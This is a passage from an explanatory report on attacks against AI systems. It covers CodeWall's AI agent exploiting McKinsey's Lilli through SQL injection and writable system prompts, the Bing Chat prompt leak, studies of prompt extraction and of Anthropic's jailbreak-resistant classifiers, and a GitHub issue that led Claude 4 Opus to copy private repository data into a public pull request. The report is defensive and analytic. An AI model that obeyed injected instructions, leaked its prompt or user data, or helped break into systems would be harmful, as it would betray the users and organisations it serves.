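CodeWall emailed McKinsey's security team on 1 March, the day after the attack. On 2 March, McKinsey's head of information security acknowledged the report and asked for detailed evidence. The same day, the firm closed the unprotected endpoints, took a development environment offline and removed the API documentation from public view. CodeWall published its account on 9 March. According to the person close to McKinsey, the first warning came at the end of February, but in both accounts the firm acted within a day or so of hearing about the flaw.

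Price also told The Stack that McKinsey's team proofread and amended the post before agreeing on a publication date. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the figures, which makes outright fabrication less likely. But McKinsey has not publicly confirmed any of them.

It is also uncertain whether CodeWall had permission. Price argues that McKinsey's published disclosure policy counted as explicit authorisation to test within its guidelines. Kiledjian replies that nobody has confirmed the policy covered Lilli's live systems, and that inviting reports of flaws doesn't mean inviting strangers to explore a production database. Kiledjian also considers nine days a short time to establish whether anyone else had used the same flaws earlier.

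CodeWall had a commercial reason to make the case sound dramatic. Its post ends with an appeal for customers, and SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents*, published in October 2026, mentions the McKinsey attack as a demonstration of the product. McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it had a reason to play the case down. The chain of flaws is the best-supported part of the story, because it is technically plausible and McKinsey confirmed that it had something to fix, while the row counts come only from CodeWall.

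### System prompts as stored data

CodeWall says that the agent could use the injection to write to the database as well as read it, and that Lilli's system prompts were stored there. These prompts contained the assistant's instructions on how to answer, how to cite sources and what to refuse.

Storing the instructions in a database makes them easy to change. In the bookkeeping service, the instruction to answer only questions about invoices might be one row in a table, which a manager could edit on a settings page without waiting for a new software release. Each time an employee asked a question, the application would read the row and put its text at the start of the prompt.

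Anyone who can read that table gets the exact instructions without having to extract them through conversation with the assistant, and anyone who can write to it can replace them. Suppose an attacker adds a sentence telling the assistant to describe one supplier's price rises as normal for the season. The next time the application loads the row, that sentence becomes part of the system prompt. When the bakery's employee asks about the supplier's price rises, the model follows the added instruction and gives a wrong answer.

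In this example, the model receives false instructions through the system prompt, which its developers reserved for their own instructions, so it has not been tricked. Training a model to rank system prompts above other text, as Ye and colleagues describe, does not defend against this attack, because a model that followed the ranking perfectly would obey the attacker's sentence more reliably than one that followed it less consistently.

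According to CodeWall, an attacker could have altered Lilli's prompts to skew financial models or strategic advice, and consultants would have had little reason to doubt a tool their own firm had built. The attacker could also have made Lilli put confidential details into answers that staff then pasted into client documents, or removed its instructions on what to refuse.

Choda (2026) points out in *McKinsey AI Platform Hack 2026*, a reconstruction by a company that sells security training, that CodeWall never says it changed a prompt. The danger is therefore inferred from the write access CodeWall reports, which is reasonable because an application that loads its instructions from a table will use whatever the table contains. The number of prompts at risk is less certain. CodeWall counts 95 "configs", which include model settings, and lists them separately from the database's contents. Wharton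 and Choda both write of 95 writable system prompts, which goes further than CodeWall's wording.

CodeWall also overstates how hard such a change would be to detect when it says that a modified prompt leaves no log trail. Kiledjian says this depends on the organisation, because a database can record every change and an application can keep earlier versions of its prompts. A tool that watches only for altered program files, however, would not detect the change.

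McKinsey didn't say in its statement whether anyone had checked the prompts for tampering. An investigation into stolen data could miss tampering, since an attacker might change the assistant's behaviour without copying any client records. Wharton recommends that, after a breach, organisations ask whether the model's behaviour changed and whether they need to recheck answers it gave in the meantime.

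Choda suggests giving the prompts their own database account, so that the account that saves searches can't alter them. An SQL injection in the search endpoint would still expose searches, but it could not rewrite the assistant's instructions. Choda also advises requiring review for prompt changes, keeping old versions, and checking prompts with a digital signature or a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text). The application could refuse to load a prompt whose fingerprint didn't match the approved one. The approved fingerprint would have to be stored separately from the prompt, or an attacker could replace both.

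### An AI or an ordinary web application?

The OECD's monitor classifies the case as an AI incident on the grounds that one AI system attacked another. The AI Incident Database also lists it, as *Incident 1412*, and an automated classification on the same page gives AI as the main cause. By contrast, D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, calls it an application-security incident that reached an AI system, and Kiledjian reaches much the same conclusion. D'Angelo co-founded Promptfoo, an AI security vendor, and might have been expected to prefer an explanation specific to AI.

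The first of the four questions, which component misread the input, goes a long way towards settling the matter. Several parts of the application failed, and the model was not one of them:

| Flaw | What went wrong | Rule broken | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open endpoints | 22 endpoints did not check who was calling | Only McKinsey's staff may use Lilli | Authentication on every endpoint |
| Field names in SQL | The database executed part of a request as a command | Callers may supply data, not commands | A fixed list of permitted names |
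| Access across users | The server did not check whose history the caller requested | Search histories are private to each employee | Authorisation for each record |
| Writable prompts | The account behind the search endpoint could change the assistant's instructions | Only the developers may set those instructions | A separate database account and controls on changes |

Each flaw needs its own repair. Requiring a login at the search endpoint keeps out strangers, but an employee could still exploit the field names pasted into the query. Correcting the SQL wouldn't protect search histories from an endpoint that returned them to anyone with the right identifier. CodeWall's timeline for 2 March mentions the endpoints and the documentation but not the faulty query, although CodeWall says McKinsey had fixed every issue before 9 March.

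Missing authentication can be enough for an attack, even without SQL injection. CodeWall's *Research & News* page describes another of its attacks, published on 31 March 2026, in which its agent found an endpoint at Boston Consulting Group that ran SQL for callers who had not logged in. Parameterised queries would not have helped, because the endpoint was designed to run the commands it received.

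Lilli's flaws were open to anybody on the internet. The attacker in this case was an AI agent, which affects how cheaply such flaws can be found. If the figures of two hours and $20 are accurate, an attacker could afford to try a great many companies. But a person could have sent the same requests, and the same repairs would have stopped either attacker. The OECD's reason for calling the case an AI incident mainly concerns the attacker's tool.

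The description "an AI was hacked" fits the writable prompts better. An attacker who can write to a web application's database can usually falsify records or damage the service, but in Lilli the same access could have changed the advice that tens of thousands of consultants received on any subject. Even so, the fix is to restrict a database account's permissions, and McKinsey would have been just as exposed if the model had resisted every jailbreak and prompt injection.

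## Prompt leaking: the instructions of Bing Chat

A faulty database query at McKinsey gave an outsider access to the assistant's instructions. Three years earlier, users had obtained the instructions of Microsoft's Bing Chat by asking the chatbot for them.

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of its new search engine, which included a chatbot. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains that the application sends the model the user's message, the recent conversation, the top search results and a "metaprompt", Microsoft's name for a system prompt. Users don't normally see the metaprompt.

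Kevin Liu, a computer science student at Stanford, assumed that the chatbot had such instructions. On 8 February he asked it, in a few ordinary sentences, what came before the conversation. Business Insider's *The GPT-powered Bing chatbot may have just revealed its secret alias* (2023) describes the exchange from Liu's screenshots. The chatbot first gave its code name, Sydney. When Liu asked about the name, the chatbot refused to disclose it but included it in the refusal. After further requests, it recited a list of rules.

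BGR's *Bing's secret AI rules powering its ChatGPT-like chat have been revealed* (2023) printed 38 of Bing Chat's instructions. Many concern tone and formatting, such as being positive and putting important words in bold. Others limit the chatbot to three searches per reply, require it to cite search results for factual statements, or forbid it from writing jokes and poems for politicians. The last rule requires it to keep the rules confidential. The list contains no passwords or keys.

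### Was the text real?

A language model can easily invent a convincing set of rules. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* warned that the text might be invented or out of date. Liu had noticed that it contained an odd date, but also that the chatbot recited similar text each time. According to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023), a second student, Marvin von Hagen, also obtained what appeared to be a list of rules.

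Business Insider asked the chatbot Liu's exact questions and got different answers, including one that the leaked text might be fabricated. These answers are only weak evidence that the leak was fake, because Microsoft could have changed the application in the meantime, and a model instructed to keep its rules confidential might well output a denial.

The code name Sydney was also limited evidence that the list of instructions was genuine. Microsoft confirmed the name, but Fortune (2023) found that a user in India had complained about a chatbot called Sydney on Microsoft's public support forum in November 2022, so someone inventing a list could have included it.

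BGR, citing The Verge, reports that Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, confirmed the rules on 14 February and called them "part of an evolving list of controls". She didn't confirm every line, and because the list keeps changing, any copy shows only the rules in use at the time. Two months later, Microsoft's document included an example metaprompt instruction about replying in the user's language of choice, which closely resembles one of the leaked rules.

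Even a genuine prompt can mislead its readers. One rule gave 2021 as the limit of the model's knowledge, so The Decoder inferred that Bing Chat ran on GPT-3.5, but according to Microsoft's document the model was GPT-4.

### Goal hijacking and prompt leaking

Less than three months before the Bing leak, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) distinguished prompt leaking from goal hijacking, in which the attacker makes the model do a different task. An employee who gets the bookkeeping assistant to write a limerick instead of explaining an invoice has hijacked its goal, but the developer's rules stay hidden.

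Perez and Ribeiro combined 35 prompts for simple applications, taken from OpenAI's page of examples, with short handwritten attacks. Goal hijacking succeeded if the model printed a sentence the attacker had chosen. They varied the wording of the attack, the target sentence and the model, and reported best success rates of 58.6% for goal hijacking and 23.6% for prompt leaking.

These rates depend heavily on the wording of the attack and on the model. The 58.6% is for a hateful sentence, and a harmless one succeeded 70% of the time. Three wordings of the request for the prompt succeeded in 2.9%, 12.1% and 23.6% of attempts. Among five versions of GPT-3, all now long out of date, the rate for goal hijacking ranged from 13.8% on the least capable to 58.6% on the most capable. The researchers took this as a sign that better models might be easier to attack, but a weak model may just be bad at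 following instructions, including an attacker's.

### Measuring a leak against the true prompt

A published leak rate depends on how much of the prompt a reply must reveal to count as a leak. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) count word-for-word copies, near copies and paraphrases. An attacker may also piece the prompt together from several replies that each reveal little.

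Researchers who know the true prompt can compare it with the attacker's copy in several ways. An exact match requires the two to be identical. A substring match requires only that one text appear inside the other. A similarity score compares their meanings, usually by converting both texts into lists of numbers, so it can also detect a paraphrase.

The choice between counting exact matches and substring matches can change the result considerably. Nayan and colleagues built AdvGuard, a defence that looks for suspicious patterns across a user's successive questions, and tested it against two automated attacks. With AdvGuard in place, exact matches fell to between 0% and 1%, depending on the model, but substring matches reached as much as 9%.

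In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) avoided the problem of partial copies by giving each model a system prompt that contained a random 16-character code. They told the model never to reveal the code, even through translation or a game. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, then tried to persuade the model to reveal it. They counted a leak only when a reply contained the exact code.

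The test started with 363 models listed in October 2026 by OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one API. The agent obtained the code from 296 of them, or 82%. Excluding 17 models that were unavailable or unsuitable, the share was 86%. Four models released later brought the number of successes to 300, of which 170 involved a language other than English, despite the explicit ban on translation.

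The 82% is the share of models that revealed the code at least once, after different numbers of attempts. It is not an attack success rate, because a model that leaks once in a thousand tries counts the same as one that leaks every time. However, the test missed partial and disguised leaks. The code was also meaningless, and Serpa and colleagues point out that a model might guard a credit card number differently.

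Searching for the secret's text would miss some leaks. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had to protect a number while answering harmless, unrelated questions. The researchers recovered secret numbers from those answers, though some models resisted better than others. They also recovered full US Social Security numbers from an agent built to resemble a commercial product.

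### When the true prompt is unknown

Like Liu, outsiders usually have nothing to compare a leaked prompt with. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) relied on agreement between attempts. Their AI agent questioned each model repeatedly, both in the same way and in different ways, and they scored how similar the answers were in meaning. They counted a score of at least 0.7 as a successful extraction, and all 41 commercial models they tested reached it.

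The method assumes that a model would give a different version each time if it were inventing its instructions. Zheng and colleagues checked this where they could find the true text. Their version of the prompt for Grok, xAI's chatbot, had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI publishes. For part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, their version had a similarity of 0.94 to text that others had recovered from the downloadable software.

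The 100% success rate includes many results that revealed little. Only Grok's prompt, 2% of the total, leaked word for word. Another 29% of the results contained detailed rules, while 68% gave little more than the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful, which a model could produce without any hidden instructions. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, where the customer normally supplies the system prompt, so some models may have had none to leak.

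Models can also be consistently wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of these never named the right one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that, without a known prompt, their score measures agreement, not accuracy. Repetition was a reason to take Liu's text seriously, but Microsoft's confirmation was much better evidence.

### Should a system prompt be secret?

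Serpa and colleagues quote OWASP's advice that developers should treat a system prompt as neither a secret nor a security control. OWASP also tells developers to keep API keys and database passwords out of the prompt.

Companies may still have good reasons to keep their prompts private. Willison observed in September 2022 that a prompt could become important intellectual property and imagined startups whose main asset was a carefully written prompt. *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* (2025) similarly calls the system prompt a valuable and confidential company asset.

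A leaked prompt can also reveal an application's defences. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model that answers more freely in an "educational context". An attacker who learns of this exception can pretend to be a teacher. Zheng and colleagues regard prompt leaking as a way to gather information for a larger attack, a concern Perez and Ribeiro also had in 2022.

These are reasons to keep a prompt secret, but developers may not be able to. Serpa and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 14,904 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions. It found 92.2% of them vulnerable to prompt extraction. Public collections on GitHub hold the prompts of more than 30 AI products.

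Telling a model not to reveal its prompt helps very little. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four models with prompts they had written. Without any protection, the extracted text had an average similarity of 0.719 to the true prompt. A simple instruction of this kind lowered the average to 0.676, though the score for Claude Opus 4.5 rose slightly. A long description of known attack methods lowered the average to 0.587. These scores don't measure what fraction of a prompt leaked, but they show that the attacker still learned a good deal.

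How much harm a leak does depends on what the developer put in the prompt. For the bookkeeping assistant, the possibilities might include:

| In the system prompt | What a leak gives away | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| The database password | Possible access to every firm's invoices | Keep the password on the server, where the model never receives it |
| A rule against showing other firms' invoices | The fact that only the model's obedience protects them | Check on the server who owns each invoice |
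| Carefully tested wording for explaining bills | Text that a competitor can copy | Assume that competitors may see it |
| An instruction to be polite | Almost nothing | No change needed |

OWASP's advice is therefore the safer basis for design. A company can still filter out requests for its prompt, which may delay a competitor or a casual attacker, but a leaked prompt shouldn't give anyone access to data. Serpa and colleagues also recommend enforcing important rules with ordinary code outside the model.

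Some developers have stopped keeping prompts secret for at least some products. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt on GitHub. The coding assistants Gemini CLI, from Google, and Codex CLI, from OpenAI, are open-source, and Zheng and colleagues note that their prompts can be recovered from the source code. A prompt is safe to publish only if it contains no secrets, which is also a good test for prompts meant to stay private.

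### Different routes to the same leak

Liu typed the request to Bing Chat, so that leak came from direct prompt injection. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) explains that prompts can also leak indirectly, through text from an outside source. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain an instruction for the bookkeeping assistant to copy its own instructions into an email to the supplier. Lilli's instructions were exposed through SQL injection, which didn't require a model to reveal anything.

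Prompt leaking is therefore an outcome that different attacks can produce. The attacker may be a user, a supplier or a stranger with access to the database, and each route needs a different fix. AdvGuard examines users' questions, so it doesn't cover instructions in a retrieved document. It would not have protected Lilli's database either, and correcting the database query would not have prevented the Bing Chat leak.

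## Jailbreaks: a public test of a safeguarded model

A jailbreak gets a model to break the safety rules its maker applies to the model itself, whereas Bing Chat broke a rule Microsoft had written for one application when it recited its instructions. The attacker is normally the user, who can type into the maker's chatbot, so the attack needs no database, outside document or third party.

Makers train their models to refuse certain requests, and some also add filters, which are separate programs that check the text going into or coming out of the model. In February 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invited the public to attack a model protected in both ways.

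### How the safeguard works

Anthropic named its filters Constitutional Classifiers. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain how they trained theirs:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, but recipes for mustard gas are not.
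2. A language model used the rules to write many sample questions and answers of both kinds.
3. Other software translated and rephrased the samples, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The researchers trained two classifiers on the results, adding a stock of harmless questions so that the classifiers would not block too much.

The input classifier checks the user's message. The output classifier scores the reply as the model produces each token, and stops the reply once the score passes a threshold. An attacker therefore has to get past both classifiers and the model's own training, and still get a useful answer.

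Before the public test, Anthropic ran a private one with a prototype. Testers tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 active participants and estimated that they spent about 4,720 hours trying. The participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much to be usable as a product.

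One report looked like a complete success at first. The researchers traced it to a programming error in the software around the output classifier. The classifier had correctly flagged the reply, but the error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag.

### The public test

The public test ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on the company's website, describes the rules and results. Participants faced eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. A Claude model graded each reply automatically by checking whether it shared enough detail with a reply from an internal model without safeguards.

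Two days into the test, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, meaning one approach that works on every question.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team, did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions but had no universal method. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

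Anthropic's headline figures are 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. According to a footnote, these cover only people who passed at least one level. In all, 13,960 people tried the test, in more than 800,000 chats and over 10,000 hours. The four who finished were 1.2% of the smaller group and 0.03% of the larger one. Both percentages count people rather than attempts, so neither is an attack success rate.

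Anthropic points out that the test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have updated them and investigated people who kept triggering them. But the test lasted only a week, and a determined attacker might work for longer or have more to gain than a prize.

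#### Is a universal jailbreak the right target?

Willison was disappointed that the private test focused on finding a single universal jailbreak. He argued that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps in the protection.

Sharma and colleagues justify the target by describing the person they most want to stop, a non-expert who needs help with many steps in a row and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. If such a person had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting ten in a row would be about 0.6%. The 60% comes from the private test, in which the most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions.

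This calculation assumes that the chance of success at each step is independent of the other steps, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. An attacker who fails can try again with another method. The public test supports Willison's objection, because two participants obtained all eight answers without a universal jailbreak, and that would be enough for someone who wanted the information, however many methods it took.

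### What the protection cost

The improved classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000. This increase was not statistically significant. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computation than running it alone.

Both figures are for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the wider set of weapons from the private test, the classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for people asking harmless questions about chemistry.

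Any comparison of safeguards needs to measure their effect on harmless requests, because a filter can stop jailbreaks by blocking nearly everything. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a simple filter that cut harmful replies from 26.5% to 2.7% on a group of commercial models. It also lowered the models' accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points.

### What changed in 2026

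The original classifiers judged the question and the answer separately, so they could miss a harmful reply that looked harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an "exchange classifier" that reads both together. It was harder to defeat but cost about 50% more to run.

To reduce the cost, they put a cheap classifier in front of an expensive one. In the final version, the cheap part is a probe, a small calculation on the numbers that the model produces internally as it writes. The model has to compute these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the bill. It screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a full classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

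final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues tested each design with paid attackers and eight questions. They counted an attack as a "high-risk" finding if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 attempts | Added computation (old design = 100) | Live traffic refused |
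|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The new design clearly saves a lot of computation, but the gain in security is less certain because there were so few findings. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk findings, so finding only one could be partly luck. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed partway through the series.

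Four attacks on the old design got the model to answer all eight questions at the half-detail standard, after an average of 27 hours' work each. Nobody managed this against the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours. That is encouraging, but paid testers hadn't found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design either. Experts working outside the reward programme did find such jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in the paper.

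Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the added computation at roughly 1% and reports an 87% drop in wrongful refusals, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the old design in the table, which refused 0.073%, the drop is about a third. The summary also attributes the 2025 universal jailbreak to a bug bounty programme, but Anthropic's earlier post reports that it was found in the public test and that the bounty programme found none.

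### Why success is hard to score

A jailbroken model may agree to help but then produce something vague or wrong, whereas an SQL injection either returns the forbidden rows or doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's abilities by applying them to a set of hard science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

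For the private test, Sharma and colleagues therefore scored replies by their content. A model without safety training answered each forbidden question, and a program turned its answers into a list of key points. A grader counted how many of these points appeared in each reply. A reply passed if it earned at least half of the unprotected model's average score.

The threshold considerably affected the results. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard, but none contained answers to more than five when the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave.

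Even the replies that passed were often poor. Sharma and colleagues concluded that testers had mostly exploited the scoring, for instance by getting very long replies that scored points through length. When the researchers ran a sample of the testers' prompts on a model with no safety training, only about 16% succeeded, probably because testers had altered the questions so much that the answers no longer contained the forbidden information.

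The attack success rate also depends on the sample of prompts. On the testers' prompts, the rate was about 14% for a Claude model with ordinary safety training and no classifiers, and 0.5% with both classifiers. In a separate automated test with 10,000 generated prompts, it was 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them. For the automated test, the researchers had removed prompts that failed even against a model without safety training, and they counted less detailed answers as successes. The 14% and 86% rates therefore can't be compared to work out how much easier one Claude model was to jailbreak than another.

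#### Judges that disagree

Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) complained in *SoK* that definitions, threat models and evaluation criteria "vary widely" in jailbreak research. "SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of paper that organises a field's findings. A revised version by Hong, Wu and colleagues covers 272 studies and adds experiments that show how much these differences matter.

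Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define a jailbreak in three steps. The attacker transforms a harmful request, *P*, that the model would normally refuse into a new prompt, *T(P)*. The model, *M*, produces the reply *R = M(T(P))*. The attack succeeds if a judge finds that the reply fulfils the original request, that is, if *Judge(R, P)* is true. The judge doesn't receive the transformed prompt, because the transformation may have hidden what the attacker wanted.

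Hong and colleagues found that this decision can determine the result. They saved the replies from one type of attack and had HarmBench, a widely used automated judge, score them twice. HarmBench marked between 3% and 18% of the replies as harmful when it was given the original request, depending on which auxiliary model had helped to write the attack, and between 83% and 94% when it was given the attacker's transformed prompt. A different judge that received only the replies marked between 27% and 61% as harmful.

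It is unclear which judge was right. A judge that compares a reply with the original request may miss harmful answers to a reworded version, while a judge that sees the attacker's prompt may rate a reply as harmful because of what the prompt contains. Hong and colleagues have not yet compared the judges' ratings with those of human readers.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the model failed to understand the attack. Ministral-8B, a small model that anyone can download, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain harmful requests. When attacks rewrote the requests, the rate fell to an average of 24.8%. That lower rate is poor evidence that the model resists jailbreaks.

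Researchers also disagree about what an attacker can do to the model. Xu and colleagues exclude attackers who can retrain it, but Hong and colleagues count malicious retraining as a jailbreak technique. A success rate for attackers who can alter the model is of little use in judging a public chatbot, whose users can only send it messages.

#### The number of attempts

Repeating an attack can make success likely even when each attempt will probably fail. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

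*New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes an October 2025 study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attack success rates for most of the defences had originally been reported as near zero. Attackers who could adjust their prompts after each failure got past most of them more than 90% of the time, and participants in a 500-person competition defeated all 12.

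The public test is better evidence about Constitutional Classifiers than the 4.4% figure from the automated test, because participants had a week to adapt their attacks. Some of the automated test's generated prompts were designed to evade classifiers, but none changed in response to failure. In the public test, the protection held for five days.

### Is a jailbreak a prompt injection?

Under the broader usage, every jailbreak is a prompt injection. Sander Schulhoff, a Learn Prompting writer, used "prompt injection" to mean tricking a model into doing anything bad and "jailbreaking" to mean the kind that breaks a company's terms of service, but he later abandoned this view. According to the security vendor Pillar Security, OWASP and MITRE still classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

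Willison distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection because he defines prompt injection as an attack that depends on joining trusted and untrusted text. Under that definition, coaxing a model that has no developer instructions into explaining how to make a weapon is a jailbreak, not prompt injection, because there are no trusted instructions to override.

Each usage prioritizes a different one of the four questions asked of every case. The broad usage classifies attacks mainly by the component that misreads the input. That component is the model in both kinds of attack, so one name covers both. Willison's usage classifies attacks mainly by the rule they break, either the application's instruction or the model maker's safety policy.

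For someone choosing a defence, Willison's distinction is more useful. Suppose the bookkeeping service from the earlier examples used classifiers trained to block chemical-weapons information. They wouldn't be trained to catch a supplier's hidden request to describe an invoice as approved, which has nothing to do with weapons. A read-only database account would limit what a misled assistant could do to the records, but it wouldn't stop an employee from jailbreaking the model.

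A single message can still be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. Anthropic's input classifier is a language model, and Sharma and colleagues place the user's whole message inside a template that tells the classifier what to do. This joins trusted and untrusted text, so a message written to mislead the classifier is a prompt injection even by Willison's definition. If it also gets forbidden content from the model, it is a jailbreak, because it has broken Anthropic's safety rules. Sharma and colleagues list prompt injection among the techniques that testers tried, so they treat it as a means of jailbreaking, which is the reverse of the broad usage.

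## Indirect prompt injection: a GitHub issue that redirected an agent

In indirect prompt injection, a third party writes an instruction that takes effect when somebody else asks an assistant for help. This differs from jailbreaking, where the person using the chatbot types the attack and reads the result.

### The 2023 demonstrations

Greshake and colleagues, who named the attack, tried it in 2023 on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they built around GPT-4. The attack depends on retrieval. A search assistant adds the text of web pages to its prompt, so anyone who can publish a page that ranks well can insert text into that prompt. The attacker doesn't need an account with the assistant and doesn't have to know who the user is.

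Greshake and colleagues compared processing an untrusted page to running a stranger's code, and described harms familiar from ordinary malware. An injected instruction could make an assistant ask for the user's password, recommend a fraudulent website, give a false summary or stop working. If the assistant kept a memory, the instruction could return in a later session. An email assistant that could send messages might pass the instruction on to other people's assistants, like a computer worm.

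The attacker often didn't need to plan the details. The researchers found that a model might run its own follow-up searches for evidence to support the attacker's false claim. They gave examples of this but no success rates, so they showed that the attack was possible on a public product but not how often it would work.

### The GitHub case

GitHub is a website where programmers store code in repositories. Anyone can read a public repository, but only people the owner has given access can read a private one. An issue is a message that reports a bug or asks for a change, and anyone with an account can normally open one on a public repository. A pull request proposes a specific change to the code, and pull requests on a public repository are also public.

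GitHub also provides software that lets AI agents do this kind of work. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. Through GitHub's MCP server, an agent can read issues and code and submit pull requests. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a post by a security company in Zurich, demonstrated an attack on this arrangement on 26 May 2025:

1. The researchers used an account with one public repository, a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones that contained personal information.
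2. Acting as the attacker, they opened an issue on the game. It asked for the author to get more recognition, which would involve reading about the author's other repositories and adding the findings to the game's public description.
3. Acting as the owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus, running in the Claude Desktop application, to look at the game's open issues.
4. The agent read the issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one.

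The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary. The attack was a demonstration using specially prepared repositories, and Invariant Labs did not report any real victims.

The instruction was in plain sight. Willison reproduces part of the issue in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. It opens with praise for the project and reads like a clumsy suggestion from a fan. The attacker did not need to hide the instruction because the owner had asked the agent to read the issues instead of reading them personally. It was still an indirect injection because it came from a third party. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) treats visibility as only one of nine ways in which prompt injections differ.

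#### Where trust failed

The attacker had very few permissions, while the agent had nearly all of the owner's:

| Party | Permissions | Part in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Could open issues on the public repository, but could not read the private ones | Wrote the issue and could read the resulting pull request |
| Owner | Could read and change all the repositories | Asked the agent to look at the open issues |
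| GitHub's MCP server | Worked through the owner's account | Carried out the tool calls it received |
| Agent | Could use the MCP server's tools on public and private repositories | Copied private information into a public pull request |

heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach private information because the server works through the user's account. GitHub would have refused the attacker's own request for a private repository, but it accepted the agent's request because the account's owner was entitled to make it. Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that everything worked as designed.

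When the model read the issue and chose its next tool call, it wrongly treated a stranger's request as the owner's. The agent's permissions then let it read private data and publish to a public page in the same session. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send the data out.

Telling the model to ignore every instruction in an issue would not solve the problem, because issues are requests for work. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that tells the reader to send a completed report to an address. The agent should send the report if the user asked it to follow the document, but if the user asked for a summary, it should only mention the instruction. In the GitHub case, the model had to infer from a short request that its job could include fixing a bug a stranger described, but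 not searching the owner's private repositories.

Claude Desktop normally asks the user to approve each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the attack. Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does. DevClass adds that approval protects users only if they check the details every time, which becomes tiring when an agent makes many calls.

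#### GitHub's response

Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. It recommended giving agents access only to the repositories they need, monitoring their tool calls and limiting each session to one repository. That limit would have stopped the agent from moving from the public game's repository to the private ones, but it would also block legitimate work that involves two repositories. Invariant Labs sells tools that enforce such rules, and DevClass cautions that these tools are not a complete fix either.

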